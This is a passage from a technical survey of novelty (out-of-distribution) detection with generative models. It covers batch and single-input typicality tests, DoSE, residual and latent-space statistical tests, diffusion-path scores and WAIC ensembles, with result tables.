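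Batching also delays the decision. An agent that waits for ten observations must either pause or act on the first nine before they are tested. It could instead test the most recent M observations at every step. In the invented example, if the inputs suddenly changed from photographs to house numbers, the average would cross the threshold after about five new images for M = 10, eight for M = 25, and fifteen for M = 100. A larger window can detect smaller differences but takes longer to detect large ones. Neither fixed batches nor sliding windows identify which inputs are unfamiliar.

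### Using the batch inside the network

Song and colleagues found a way to use a batch that relies on more than its average likelihood. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract the mean of their inputs and divide by the standard deviation. These statistics come from the current batch during training, but afterwards the network normally uses fixed averages from the training data. Song and colleagues left the layers in training mode while scoring new images.

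| RealNVP trained on | Tested on | Fixed statistics, bits per dimension | Batch statistics, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |

The change hardly affects the likelihood of familiar images but greatly lowers that of unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar images now correctly rank as less likely. The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar images with little variation produce internal values close to the average, where density is high, and that rescaling by the batch's own small standard deviation pushes those values away from the average.

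In their calculation for a two-dimensional flow, the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar source fell from −1.92 to −2.38, which is still wrongly higher than the familiar source's −2.84. The rescaling argument gives the correct direction of the effect but does not explain its size in real networks.

Their detector scores each test image twice, once in a batch where 10% of the images come from the test source and once in a batch where 90% do, with training images making up the rest. A large change in the image's log-likelihood between the two batches suggests that it is unfamiliar. For the RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.00 on SVHN, 0.98 on ImageNet and 0.99 on LSUN. The method can also work when the likelihoods of single images don't separate the test source from the training data. With a FashionMNIST model, its AUROC on Japanese characters was 1.00, compared with 0.47 for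 raw likelihood and 0.45 for a two-sided likelihood test.

The advantage shrinks when the batch contains few test images. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the result of comparing fixed statistics with batch statistics fell from 0.99 to 0.76 on SVHN and from 0.89 to 0.62 on ImageNet when only 15% of the batch was test images. All the test images in a batch also came from one source. In a mixed stream, unfamiliar images would shift the statistics that the network uses for familiar ones, which could cause false alarms. The method also requires batch normalization, which Glow, for example, does not use.

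### Keeping many likelihoods per input

Another way to retain more information is to compute several likelihoods for each input. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a probabilistic circuit, which builds a large distribution from small ones. Its sum nodes mix distributions over the same variables, and its product nodes combine distributions over separate variables. Every node is a probability distribution over some part of the input, so one pass through the circuit yields a list of likelihoods, L(x).

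The test averages these lists over a batch and measures the distance to the list expected for familiar data, μ:

d = ‖ (1/M) Σ L(xₘ) − μ ‖

For a suitable type of circuit, one can compute μ and the covariance matrix Σ_L of the list exactly from the trained model. The threshold τ then follows from a formula:

τ² = Tr(Σ_L)/M + z √(2 Tr(Σ_L²))/M

The first term is the squared distance that chance would produce on average, and the second adds a margin, where z = 1.645 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The test needs no held-out data. It also shows which nodes contribute most to the distance. In one example with handwritten digits, the nodes that best distinguished eights from zeros covered the middle of the image, where an eight has an extra stroke.

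The next table gives averages over five tabular datasets, such as census records and readings from healthy and faulty electric drives. In each experiment, one class was familiar and another unfamiliar.

| Batch size | Detection rate, typicality | Detection rate, circuit | False alarms, typicality | False alarms, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.2% | 71.6% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 98.7% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
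| 1,000 | 85.1% | 100% | 75.3% | 17.8% |

On this data, the circuit test flagged only 4% of unfamiliar single inputs, but it was much better at detecting unfamiliar batches of ten or more.

The false-alarm columns show the effect of calibrating the typicality test on model samples instead of real data. Bhumika K and colleagues used samples from the circuit because they assumed that no held-out data would be available. No model matches its source perfectly, and the test detects the mismatch when the batch of real data is large enough. The 75.3% is therefore not a fair estimate for the original typicality test, which sets its threshold on held-out data to account for this error.

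The circuit's own test has the same weakness. Its false-alarm rate for batches of 1,000 was 17.8% on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, but 82.3% at the full 28 by 28, because the circuit modelled the larger images poorly. The method also handles only discrete values so far. It detects some differences that the average likelihood misses, but not all, since two different sources can still give every node the same average likelihood.

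### Familiar by default

All these tests treat a batch as familiar unless there is enough evidence against it, so a batch can pass because it is familiar or because it is too small to provide much evidence. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, 58% of pairs of SVHN images passed because two images provided too little evidence.

Nalisnick and colleagues say that a safety-critical application should start from the opposite hypothesis, that the inputs are not typical, and require evidence to reject it. With small batches, an agent using this test would usually stop instead of acting.

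The reversed test requires some description of how unfamiliar inputs score, which Nalisnick and colleagues suggest getting from additional datasets. The test then loses the advantage of needing only familiar data. Matching likelihoods also cause a different problem in the reversed test. If the additional data included letters that a clothing model scores exactly like clothes, no average likelihood could rule out letters, and the agent would never be allowed to act.

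## Scoring a single input by several statistics of the model

An agent that must react to each observation as it arrives cannot average over a batch, but it can gather more evidence by measuring each input in several ways.

A flow such as Glow already computes two such statistics, because its log-likelihood is the sum of a latent part (the Gaussian log-density of the latent point) and a volume part. When Nalisnick and colleagues scored images of house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the two parts deviated in opposite directions, and the total was unusual only because the volume part deviated more. If the deviations had been equal in size, the total would have looked ordinary.

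The invented figures below, in nats, show how this can happen. The average for familiar inputs corresponds to about 3.5 bits per dimension, a realistic value for small photographs. The two parts vary independently.

| | Latent part | Volume part | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, average | −4,400 | −3,000 | −7,400 |
| Familiar images, standard deviation | 100 | 100 | 141 |
| New image | −4,800 | −2,600 | −7,400 |

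The new image's log-likelihood equals the average for familiar images, so no one-sided or two-sided threshold on it would flag the new image without also flagging most familiar ones. But each part is four standard deviations from its own average. If both parts are Gaussian, only about one familiar image in nine million has a pair of values this improbable.

Similarly, the typicality test on single images has an AUROC of only 0.634 for CIFAR-10 photographs under a Glow trained on CelebA faces. Yet a plot of the latent part against the volume part shows the photographs clearly displaced from the faces.

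### Density of states estimation

That plot comes from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Warren Morningstar and colleagues proposed DoSE, a general method for using such differences. In physics, the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of a property, such as energy. DoSE estimates how common a model's measurements are among familiar inputs.

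1. Train a density model, keeping some familiar inputs aside.
2. Choose several statistics that the model can compute for any input. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood, the latent part and the volume part. For a VAE, there are five, including the reconstruction term, the KL term and the entropy of the encoder's distribution over codes.
3. Compute every statistic for every training input.
4. Fit a density to the resulting values.
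5. Check that the held-out inputs score like the training inputs. If they don't, the model has memorised its training data, and new familiar inputs will look unusual.
6. Choose what share of held-out inputs to reject, and set the threshold accordingly.

For step 4, the simpler option is a kernel density estimate for each statistic, which places a narrow bell curve at each training value and averages the curves. The novelty score adds up the results:

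score(x) = −Σⱼ log KDEⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

where Tⱼ(x) is the j-th statistic. An input gets a high score if any of its statistics is rare, whether it is too high or too low. The detector that pairs likelihood with intrinsic dimension also uses two measurements, but it has a fixed direction for each.

Adding separate estimates does not account for how the statistics vary together. Suppose the latent and volume parts have a correlation of 0.9 among familiar images, and a new image is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither value is rare, and their sum is average, so all three of Glow's statistics look normal. But the combination is about as improbable as a single Gaussian value 6.7 standard deviations from its mean. The second option for step 4 can detect such a combination. It rescales the statistics to remove their correlations, then fits a one-class support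 vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training points.

### What the bias-variance bound covers

Morningstar and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Let P be the familiar source, H its entropy, and q the density that the detector uses. For a batch of M inputs,

Pr( | −(1/M) Σ log q(xₘ) − H | ≥ ε ) · ε² ≤ KL(P ‖ q)² + Var[log q(x)] / M

The left side contains the probability that a familiar batch falls outside the typical range. Let Y be the quantity inside the bars. Its mean is KL(P ‖ q), because the average of −log q(x) under P exceeds the entropy of P by exactly that amount. Its variance is Var[log q(x)] / M. The mean of Y² is therefore the right side, and applying Markov's inequality to Y² gives the bound.

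The KL term is the bias and the other term is the variance. Ordinary training reduces only the bias. The variance hardly matters for a large batch, but it is not reduced at all when M = 1. For a perfect model of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the bias is zero and the variance is 1,536, so with ε = 392 nats the bound is 1%. A misfit of 200 nats would raise the bound to 27%. Measuring deviations from the average score of familiar data instead of from H removes the KL term and avoids most of that increase.

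The bound only limits false alarms on familiar inputs, so a density could satisfy it and still fail to detect anything unfamiliar. It also depends on the unknown entropy H. The researchers combined the statistics instead of choosing the best one because several were indistinguishable when compared using an estimate of the bound.

### Results and weak points of DoSE

The next table gives AUROCs for single images. The FashionMNIST row used a VAE and the others used Glow.

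| Trained on | Tested on | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, kernel | DoSE, support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

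The gain is largest where the parts of the likelihood cancel, as with CelebA and CIFAR-10. The last row is an easier test than usual. This VAE had a code of only two numbers, and its raw likelihood already detected digits well.

DoSE can only detect differences that change at least one of its statistics. Turning CIFAR-10 photographs upside down leaves their textures almost intact, and the kernel version detected the inverted images with an AUROC of 0.533. Its AUROC was 0.507 for mirrored photographs but 0.945 for mirrored faces, which is surprising given how symmetrical faces are. The cause may be some trace of how the face collection was prepared.

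Adding useless statistics does surprisingly little harm. When the researchers added 10,000 random numbers with the same distribution for clothes and digits, the AUROC fell by about 0.01. These numbers add noise with a standard deviation of about 71 nats to the summed score, so for the AUROC to fall so little, typical digits must have scored some 200 nats worse than typical clothes. Statistics that always look perfectly normal for unfamiliar inputs do more harm, and about 80 of them lowered the AUROC by the same amount.

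The method takes little compute. Glow's three statistics come from a single likelihood evaluation, while the VAE's require 16 random codes per image. Evaluating the fitted density at these few values takes little time by comparison.

### Residuals that should look like noise

DoSE reduces an input to a few totals, whereas Wang and colleagues kept all 3,072 values and tested for patterns among them. They subtracted an autoregressive model's mean prediction from each value and divided by the usual size of the error, which gave a sequence of residuals. For familiar inputs and a good model, these residuals should be *white noise*, meaning that they have constant variance and are uncorrelated with one another. For unfamiliar inputs, the residuals should still contain some structure.

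The test uses the Box–Pierce statistic from time-series analysis:

Q = D Σₗ ρ̂ₗ²

Here D is the number of values, ρ̂ₗ is the estimated correlation between residuals l places apart, and the sum runs over L chosen distances. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with L degrees of freedom, which has mean L and variance 2L. With ten distances, familiar images should therefore score about 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. A true correlation of 0.1 at one distance would add 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31.

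Real residuals may not be independent or Gaussian, so the researchers recommend setting the threshold from the scores of familiar images. They included only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image, which are multiples of 96 for a 32 by 32 colour image. Correlations at other distances tended to add noise.

The table gives AUROCs for the test applied to deep autoregressive models and to a linear model, which amounts to a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels.

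| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Deep model, likelihood | Deep model, white noise | Linear model, likelihood | Linear model, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
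| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The linear model reproduced the 2018 reversal almost perfectly, so the failure is not limited to deep networks. Combined with the white-noise test, it also beat the deep model on five of the six pairs. A linear model of pixels does not represent objects such as dogs or faces. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not necessarily measure whether a detector captures what an image depicts, since simple correlations between pixels are often enough to separate the collections.

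The test misses any departure that leaves the residuals uncorrelated at the chosen distances. It can also miss very plain images, because when the model predicts every value almost exactly, the residuals and Q are all near zero. The deep version requires one pass through the network, and the linear version requires little more than a matrix multiplication.

### Goodness of fit in the latent space

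The latent point of a flow is another sequence that can be tested. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), Bomatter, Geary and Gouk used continuous normalizing flows, in which a network outputs a velocity that gradually turns random noise into an image. Running the flow backwards turns an image into a latent point. For familiar images, this point should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian.

That Gaussian is *factorised*, meaning its coordinates are independent and identically distributed, so one latent point with 3,072 coordinates is equivalent to 3,072 draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. Classical tests that normally need a large sample can therefore work on a single image.

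The method uses two such tests. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, checks whether the coordinates have the right distribution. It sorts them so that z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ and computes

A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D₊₁₋ᵢ₎))]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. A wrong mean, variance or shape increases A. Because of the sorting, the original order of the coordinates has no effect.

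The second test depends on the order of the coordinates. It applies a Fourier transform to the latent point and divides the standard deviation of the power at different frequencies by the mean power. For white noise this ratio should be 1. Repeating patterns concentrate the power in a few frequencies and raise the ratio. Multiplying every coordinate by the same constant doesn't change the ratio, but the Anderson–Darling test detects this scaling.

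The method combines the two statistics by converting each into the share of familiar calibration images with a lower or equal value, then taking the larger share. An image at 0.90 on one test and 0.97 on the other scores 0.97. If the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.95 on this combined score would flag about 9.75% of familiar images rather than 5%, because an image can exceed it on either test. The method therefore splits the calibration data in half, using the first half to compute the shares and the second to set the threshold for the combined score.

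Bomatter and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms. If the target rate is α and there are n calibration images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

With 5,000 images, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 20%. Reducing the two extra terms to one percentage point would take more than a million images. A tighter argument lowers the limit to about 7.7%. Once the first half of the data has fixed the score, only the second half's error in estimating the threshold matters, so only the last term is needed. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, actual false-alarm rates were close to the target.

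This guarantee holds even if the flow is inaccurate, as long as future familiar inputs come independently from the same source as the calibration images. The same calibration would give an equivalent guarantee to nearly any continuous score, including a useless one, because the guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs pass.

Detection was good on most pairs. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. When CIFAR-10 was the novel dataset, the AUROC was 0.986 with a model trained on SVHN and 0.910 with one trained on CelebA. DoSE scored only 0.432 on CelebA with the same flow trained on CIFAR-10, far below its original 0.976 with Glow, so its choice of statistics doesn't transfer reliably between models.

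Another experiment applied 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE. The latent tests detected JPEG compression well (0.97) but were weaker on fog (0.64) and altered contrast (0.60). The Anderson–Darling test was more sensitive to brightness, and the frequency test was more sensitive to motion blur.

Any unfamiliar image passes if its latent point has normally distributed coordinates and a flat power spectrum, even if the coordinates depend on one another in ways that don't affect either property. The method also raises false alarms on familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the network maps a plain area to a visible patch in the latent space instead of noise, and the Anderson–Darling test flags the patch.

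Solving the flow backwards takes up most of the running time because it requires many network evaluations. Sorting and Fourier transforms add almost nothing. Computing a full likelihood took about 0.36 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware, and this method avoids the likelihood's volume calculation.

### Combining tests through p-values

A p-value is the probability that a familiar input would score at least as high as the one under test. This gives unlike statistics a common scale. Bergamin and colleagues used p-values to combine the typicality test with Rao's score test, which measures how strongly an input would change the model's weights if training continued on it. In their simplified version,

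S = Σₖ gₖ² / Fₖ

where gₖ is the derivative of the input's log-likelihood with respect to weight k, and Fₖ is the average square of that derivative over the training data. After training, the derivatives roughly cancel over familiar data, so unusually large ones suggest a mismatch.

Fisher's method combines k p-values into X² = −2 Σ ln pⱼ. If the tests are independent and the input is familiar, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 0.04 and 0.05 give X² = 12.4 and a combined p-value of about 0.014, which is stronger evidence of novelty than either test gives alone.

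The paper gives two examples in which one test succeeds and the other fails, using a standard Gaussian model whose only adjustable weights are its means. An all-zero input produces no gradient, so the score test passes it, while the typicality test flags it because its density is far too high. The score test does better on Gaussian samples with all minus signs removed, which the typicality test can't detect. Given two such inputs, the score test adds them together and measures the squared length of the sum. In 3,072 dimensions this averages about 10,050, against 6,144 for genuine pairs, a difference of some 25 standard deviations. The score test needs at least two inputs to detect this change, because its statistic for a single input is just the squared length, which stays the same when the minus signs are removed.

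Results for single images varied with the model.

| Model and training data | Tested on | Typicality | Score test | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ with dropout, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Glow (RMSProp), FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| PixelCNN++ (second model), CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| Glow (Adam), CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |

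Combining two tests helps when both are informative, but a test that performs at chance weakens the result, as in the second row. On SVHN, Fisher's method did better than DoSE with all five models when both used the same two statistics. Bergamin and colleagues suggest that this is because Fisher's method uses the assumption that high values indicate novelty, whereas DoSE treats low values as equally strong evidence of it. On CIFAR-100, no combination reached 0.6.

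P-values can also help control the *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged inputs that are in fact familiar. This can be high even when the false-alarm rate is low. If ten of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false flags, so at least nine flags in ten are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses this by sorting the p-values of a whole collection of inputs and using them to choose the threshold. It worked on the FashionMNIST models, but on CIFAR-10 it kept the false discovery rate below the chosen level only when that level was not too strict. Because it needs a collection, it suits cleaning a dataset better than making immediate decisions.

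The score test takes a lot of computation and memory because it needs a derivative for every weight in the model, computed separately for each input, and a stored value of Fₖ for every weight. It also tended to do worse with larger models, perhaps because the simplified formula ignores interactions between weights.

### The path from image to noise

Diffusion models provide many more measurements, because they process an image at a series of noise levels. At each level, the network estimates the noise in the image, and this estimate also indicates the direction in which the density rises fastest.

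Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used these estimates to describe the path an image follows as a diffusion model turns it into noise. Their method, DiffPath, runs this process in ten deterministic steps. The overall size of the network's outputs measures how fast the image changes, and the difference between successive outputs measures how sharply the path bends. A kernel density estimate then records which values are common among familiar images.

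With a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091 on SVHN. With a model trained on ImageNet, and on neither CIFAR-10 nor SVHN, the speed of the path reached 0.856 and its curvature reached 0.965. DiffPath can monitor a new source without training a new network, using only the path measurements of some familiar images.

The one-number version measures only size and ignores direction. Reversing the sign of every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, produces a mirror-image path with the same speed and curvature, and this version detected such images with an AUROC of 0.500. In Heng and colleagues' calculation for Gaussian sources, the statistic depends only on how far a source's mean lies from zero, so it can't distinguish two sources whose means lie at equal distances in different directions. A six-number version sums the first, second and third powers of the outputs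 and of their differences. It keeps the signs, and detected the reversed images with an AUROC of 0.994.

The table compares diffusion-based novelty scores on twelve pairs of datasets. Only DiffPath uses one network for all twelve pairs, while the other methods train a separate network for each in-distribution dataset.

| Score | Average AUROC | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.689 | 1,000 |
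| Add noise, reconstruct, compare (DDPM-OOD) | 0.746 | 350 |
| Mask parts, fill them in, compare (LMD) | 0.865 | 10,000 |
| Size of the output at several noise levels (MSMA) | 0.945 | 10 |
| DiffPath, six numbers, ImageNet model | 0.850 | 10 |
| DiffPath, six numbers, CelebA model | 0.931 | 10 |

The CelebA model's advantage comes mainly from pairs that involve faces. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored only 0.590.

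Careless resizing can inflate such results. The ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA images must be shrunk. With this difference in blur, DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999. When the researchers first shrank the CelebA images to 32 by 32 and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

DiffPath has also worked on scientific data. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.929 to 0.993 for the six-number version, using diffusion models trained from scratch. But it also reports that in ordinary flow-matching models, a newer type of model related to diffusion models, unfamiliar inputs follow straight paths that look just like those of familiar inputs. The shape of the path may then give no sign that an input is unfamiliar, although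 the latent tests can still examine where the path ends.

### Reconstruction error and sensitivity

Several diffusion scores assume that a network trained on familiar images will remove noise less accurately from unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures this accuracy at many noise levels and keeps the results as a list, which preserves some information about how an image differs from the familiar ones.

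*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the network's uncertainty. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the covariance of these images describes how they vary. EigenScore estimates this covariance from how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. It then adds up the largest eigenvalues, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions, and treats a high total as a sign of novelty. It improved on the best earlier method by up to five percentage points of AUROC. The method is slow because each direction takes repeated pairs of network evaluations, at several noise levels and for several draws of noise.

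Its argument for why unfamiliar images should score higher has a gap. A network trained on familiar images must do worse on unfamiliar ones than a network trained on those would. It need not do worse than it does on familiar images, which may be harder to denoise. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, make this precise by splitting the difference in average reconstruction error into two terms:

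error on unfamiliar − error on familiar = difference in difficulty + mismatch

The mismatch is never negative, but the difference in difficulty can be, and it may outweigh the mismatch. This closely resembles the split of log-likelihood into entropy and misfit. Suppose the familiar inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1, the unfamiliar ones have variance 0.01, and the added noise has variance 1. The best denoiser for the familiar source halves the noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.5 on familiar numbers and about 0.25 on unfamiliar ones. The difference in difficulty is −0.49 and the mismatch is 0.24, so the unfamiliar numbers look more familiar than the familiar ones. EigenScore would not help here, because this denoiser responds equally to small changes everywhere, so every input gets the same score.

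DUO therefore adds a second measurement, the sensitivity of an intermediate layer of the network. It shifts the noisy image slightly in random directions, records how the layer's output changes, and adds up the variances in the directions of greatest change. It chooses the layer that best distinguishes familiar images from their rotated and flipped copies, so the choice requires no unfamiliar data. This favours layers that respond to orientation, but the unfamiliar images encountered later may differ in other ways.

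On twelve pairs of collections, DUO's average AUROC was about six percentage points above the strongest earlier method, EigenScore, and it ran more than 30 times faster. Its final score is a weighted average of the two standardised measurements,

score = γ · z_reconstruction + (1 − γ) · z_sensitivity

with γ set from familiar data. Such an average can still cancel. With equal weights, an image three standard deviations below average in reconstruction error and three above in sensitivity would score zero, just like an average familiar image. Fitting a joint density to the two measurements, as DoSE can, would flag that image.

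## Scoring with an ensemble of generative models

If a density model is wrong far from its training data, a second model trained in the same way from a different random start will probably be wrong in a different way. The two should agree on familiar inputs, where plenty of data constrains both models. An *ensemble* of several such models therefore provides a check that a single model can't. If its members give an input very different log-likelihoods, none of those values is trustworthy, even if they are all high.

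This approach treats the 2018 reversal as an estimation error. It measures disagreement between models, and perfect density models would agree about every input. If house numbers got a high density even under a perfect model because they are simple, an ensemble would not detect them.

### The WAIC score

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, proposed the best-known score of this kind:

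WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) across the models − variance of log p(x) across the models

It takes four steps.

1. Train five density models on the full set of familiar data, each with different random initial weights.
2. Compute a new input's log-likelihood under each model.
3. Subtract the variance of the five values from their mean.
4. Flag the input if the result is below a threshold set from held-out familiar inputs.

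The name comes from a criterion that Watanabe introduced in 2010 for a different purpose. It estimates the gap between a model's likelihoods on its training data and on new data from the same source, based on how much the log-likelihood varies over the *posterior*. The posterior is the distribution of model weights that remain plausible given the training data. Sampling exactly from the posterior of a large network is impractical, so Choi and colleagues used five separately trained models. They argue that the randomness of ordinary training makes each trained network an approximate posterior sample.

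The case for using WAIC to detect novelty rests on experiments, because Watanabe's theory does not justify this use. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) points out that the theory assumes the source of the data stays the same, which a novelty detector cannot assume. Nalisnick and colleagues also say in their 2019 typicality paper that nobody has given a rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure how well data fit a model.

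### Averaging and penalising variance

Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models in 2018, but their result is not evidence against WAIC because averaging, unlike WAIC, does not penalise disagreement between models. Suppose five models give an image log-likelihoods of −5,085, −5,042, −5,000, −4,958 and −4,915 nats (invented figures). The average of the five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest, so its logarithm, here about −4,917, is at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, below the highest value. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −5,000. If all five models rank two images the same way, neither average can reverse the order.

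The variance penalty can. The variance of the five values is about 3,600, so the WAIC score is about −8,600.

But the formula subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the result depends on the units. Multiplying every log-likelihood by a constant c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c². The table applies the formula in three units to a hypothetical photograph (mean −7,000 nats, standard deviation 10 nats) and a hypothetical image of a house number (mean −5,000 nats, standard deviation 60 nats). Lower scores indicate novelty.

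| Unit | Photograph | House number | Ranked as more novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats | −7,000 − 100 = −7,100 | −5,000 − 3,600 = −8,600 | House number |
| Base-10 logarithms | −3,040 − 19 = −3,059 | −2,171 − 679 = −2,850 | Photograph |
| Nats per dimension (divided by 3,072) | −2.279 − 0.00001 = −2.279 | −1.628 − 0.0004 = −1.628 | Photograph |

Changing the base of the logarithm is enough to reverse the ranking. Using log-likelihoods per dimension, as they are usually reported, makes the variance penalty negligible. One could weight the variance, but choosing a good weight would require unfamiliar examples.

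### Results and a puzzle

The table shows Choi and colleagues' AUROCs for a single model and for the five-model WAIC score. The models were Glows for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for FashionMNIST.

| Trained on | Tested on | One model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |
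| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.920 | 0.987 |

The score went from ranking house numbers almost perfectly backwards to detecting them perfectly, without any unfamiliar examples or a background model. Like DoSE, it did not detect photographs turned upside down, probably because their textures are familiar and the models therefore disagree little. ODIN, which uses a classifier's confidence, reached 0.842 on the same images but needs labelled training data.

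The ensemble also detected images that had been altered to get a high likelihood. For the FashionMNIST models, the AUROC on such images rose from 0.001 to 1.000. An ensemble suits this task because an alteration that exploits one network's quirks may not work on the others. On credit-card transactions, where the unfamiliar inputs were fraudulent, the ensemble made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.946 for one model.

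Choi and colleagues did not expect the score to work so well. They tested it on a toy problem by fitting ten Gaussians to slightly different samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian. The best WAIC score was at the centre, where samples almost never fall.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the fitted Gaussians differ only in their centres, which vary around the true centre with variance τ² in each coordinate. For an input at distance r from the true centre, the mean log-likelihood is a constant minus r²/2, and the variance is another constant plus τ²r². Together they give

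WAIC(x) = constant − (½ + τ²) r²

The variance penalty also grows with distance, so it makes the preference for the centre stronger.

Glow places house numbers closer to the centre of its latent space than photographs, so by this reasoning WAIC should have missed them. The researchers say WAIC detected them because their position varied more from model to model. Across the datasets they plotted, the average distance of the latent points from the centre ranged from 42 to 54, and this average varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. They suggest that the likelihoods of very different images depend heavily on a network's initial weights and design. For comparison, they also scored images by how far their latent points lay from the sphere where Gaussian samples concentrate, which gave an AUROC of only 0.744 on SVHN and 0.229 on CelebA.

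They also tried the idea on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN provides no likelihood, so they used the variance of the discriminators' outputs as the score. With CIFAR-10 as training data, this raised the AUROC on CelebA from 0.572 to 0.744 but lowered it on SVHN from 0.683 to 0.623. Their FashionMNIST results for GANs are unreliable because all eight figures are identical to those they list elsewhere for the KL term of a VAE, presumably because one list was copied by mistake.

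In early experiments, the FashionMNIST ensemble did poorly on every unfamiliar dataset. The researchers found that the VAE's pixel errors were about as large for clothes as for digits, although the reconstructed digits were barely recognisable. They fixed the problem by retraining with the weight of the KL term reduced to a tenth. But they noticed it only because they had unfamiliar images to test on, which a user of the method might not have.

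### Attempts to reproduce the result

In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 result with five of their own Glow models. Their histogram shows the SVHN scores overlapping the CIFAR-10 scores or lying above them, so WAIC could not identify the SVHN images as unfamiliar. They did not report an AUROC. The known differences between their training and Choi and colleagues' were the optimiser and the use of early stopping, but changing either made no difference.

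Other groups did report AUROCs, all with ensembles of five models.

| Work | Density model | Trained on | Tested on | Raw likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| *The Signal in the Noise* | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| Choi and colleagues | VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
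| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | VAE | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
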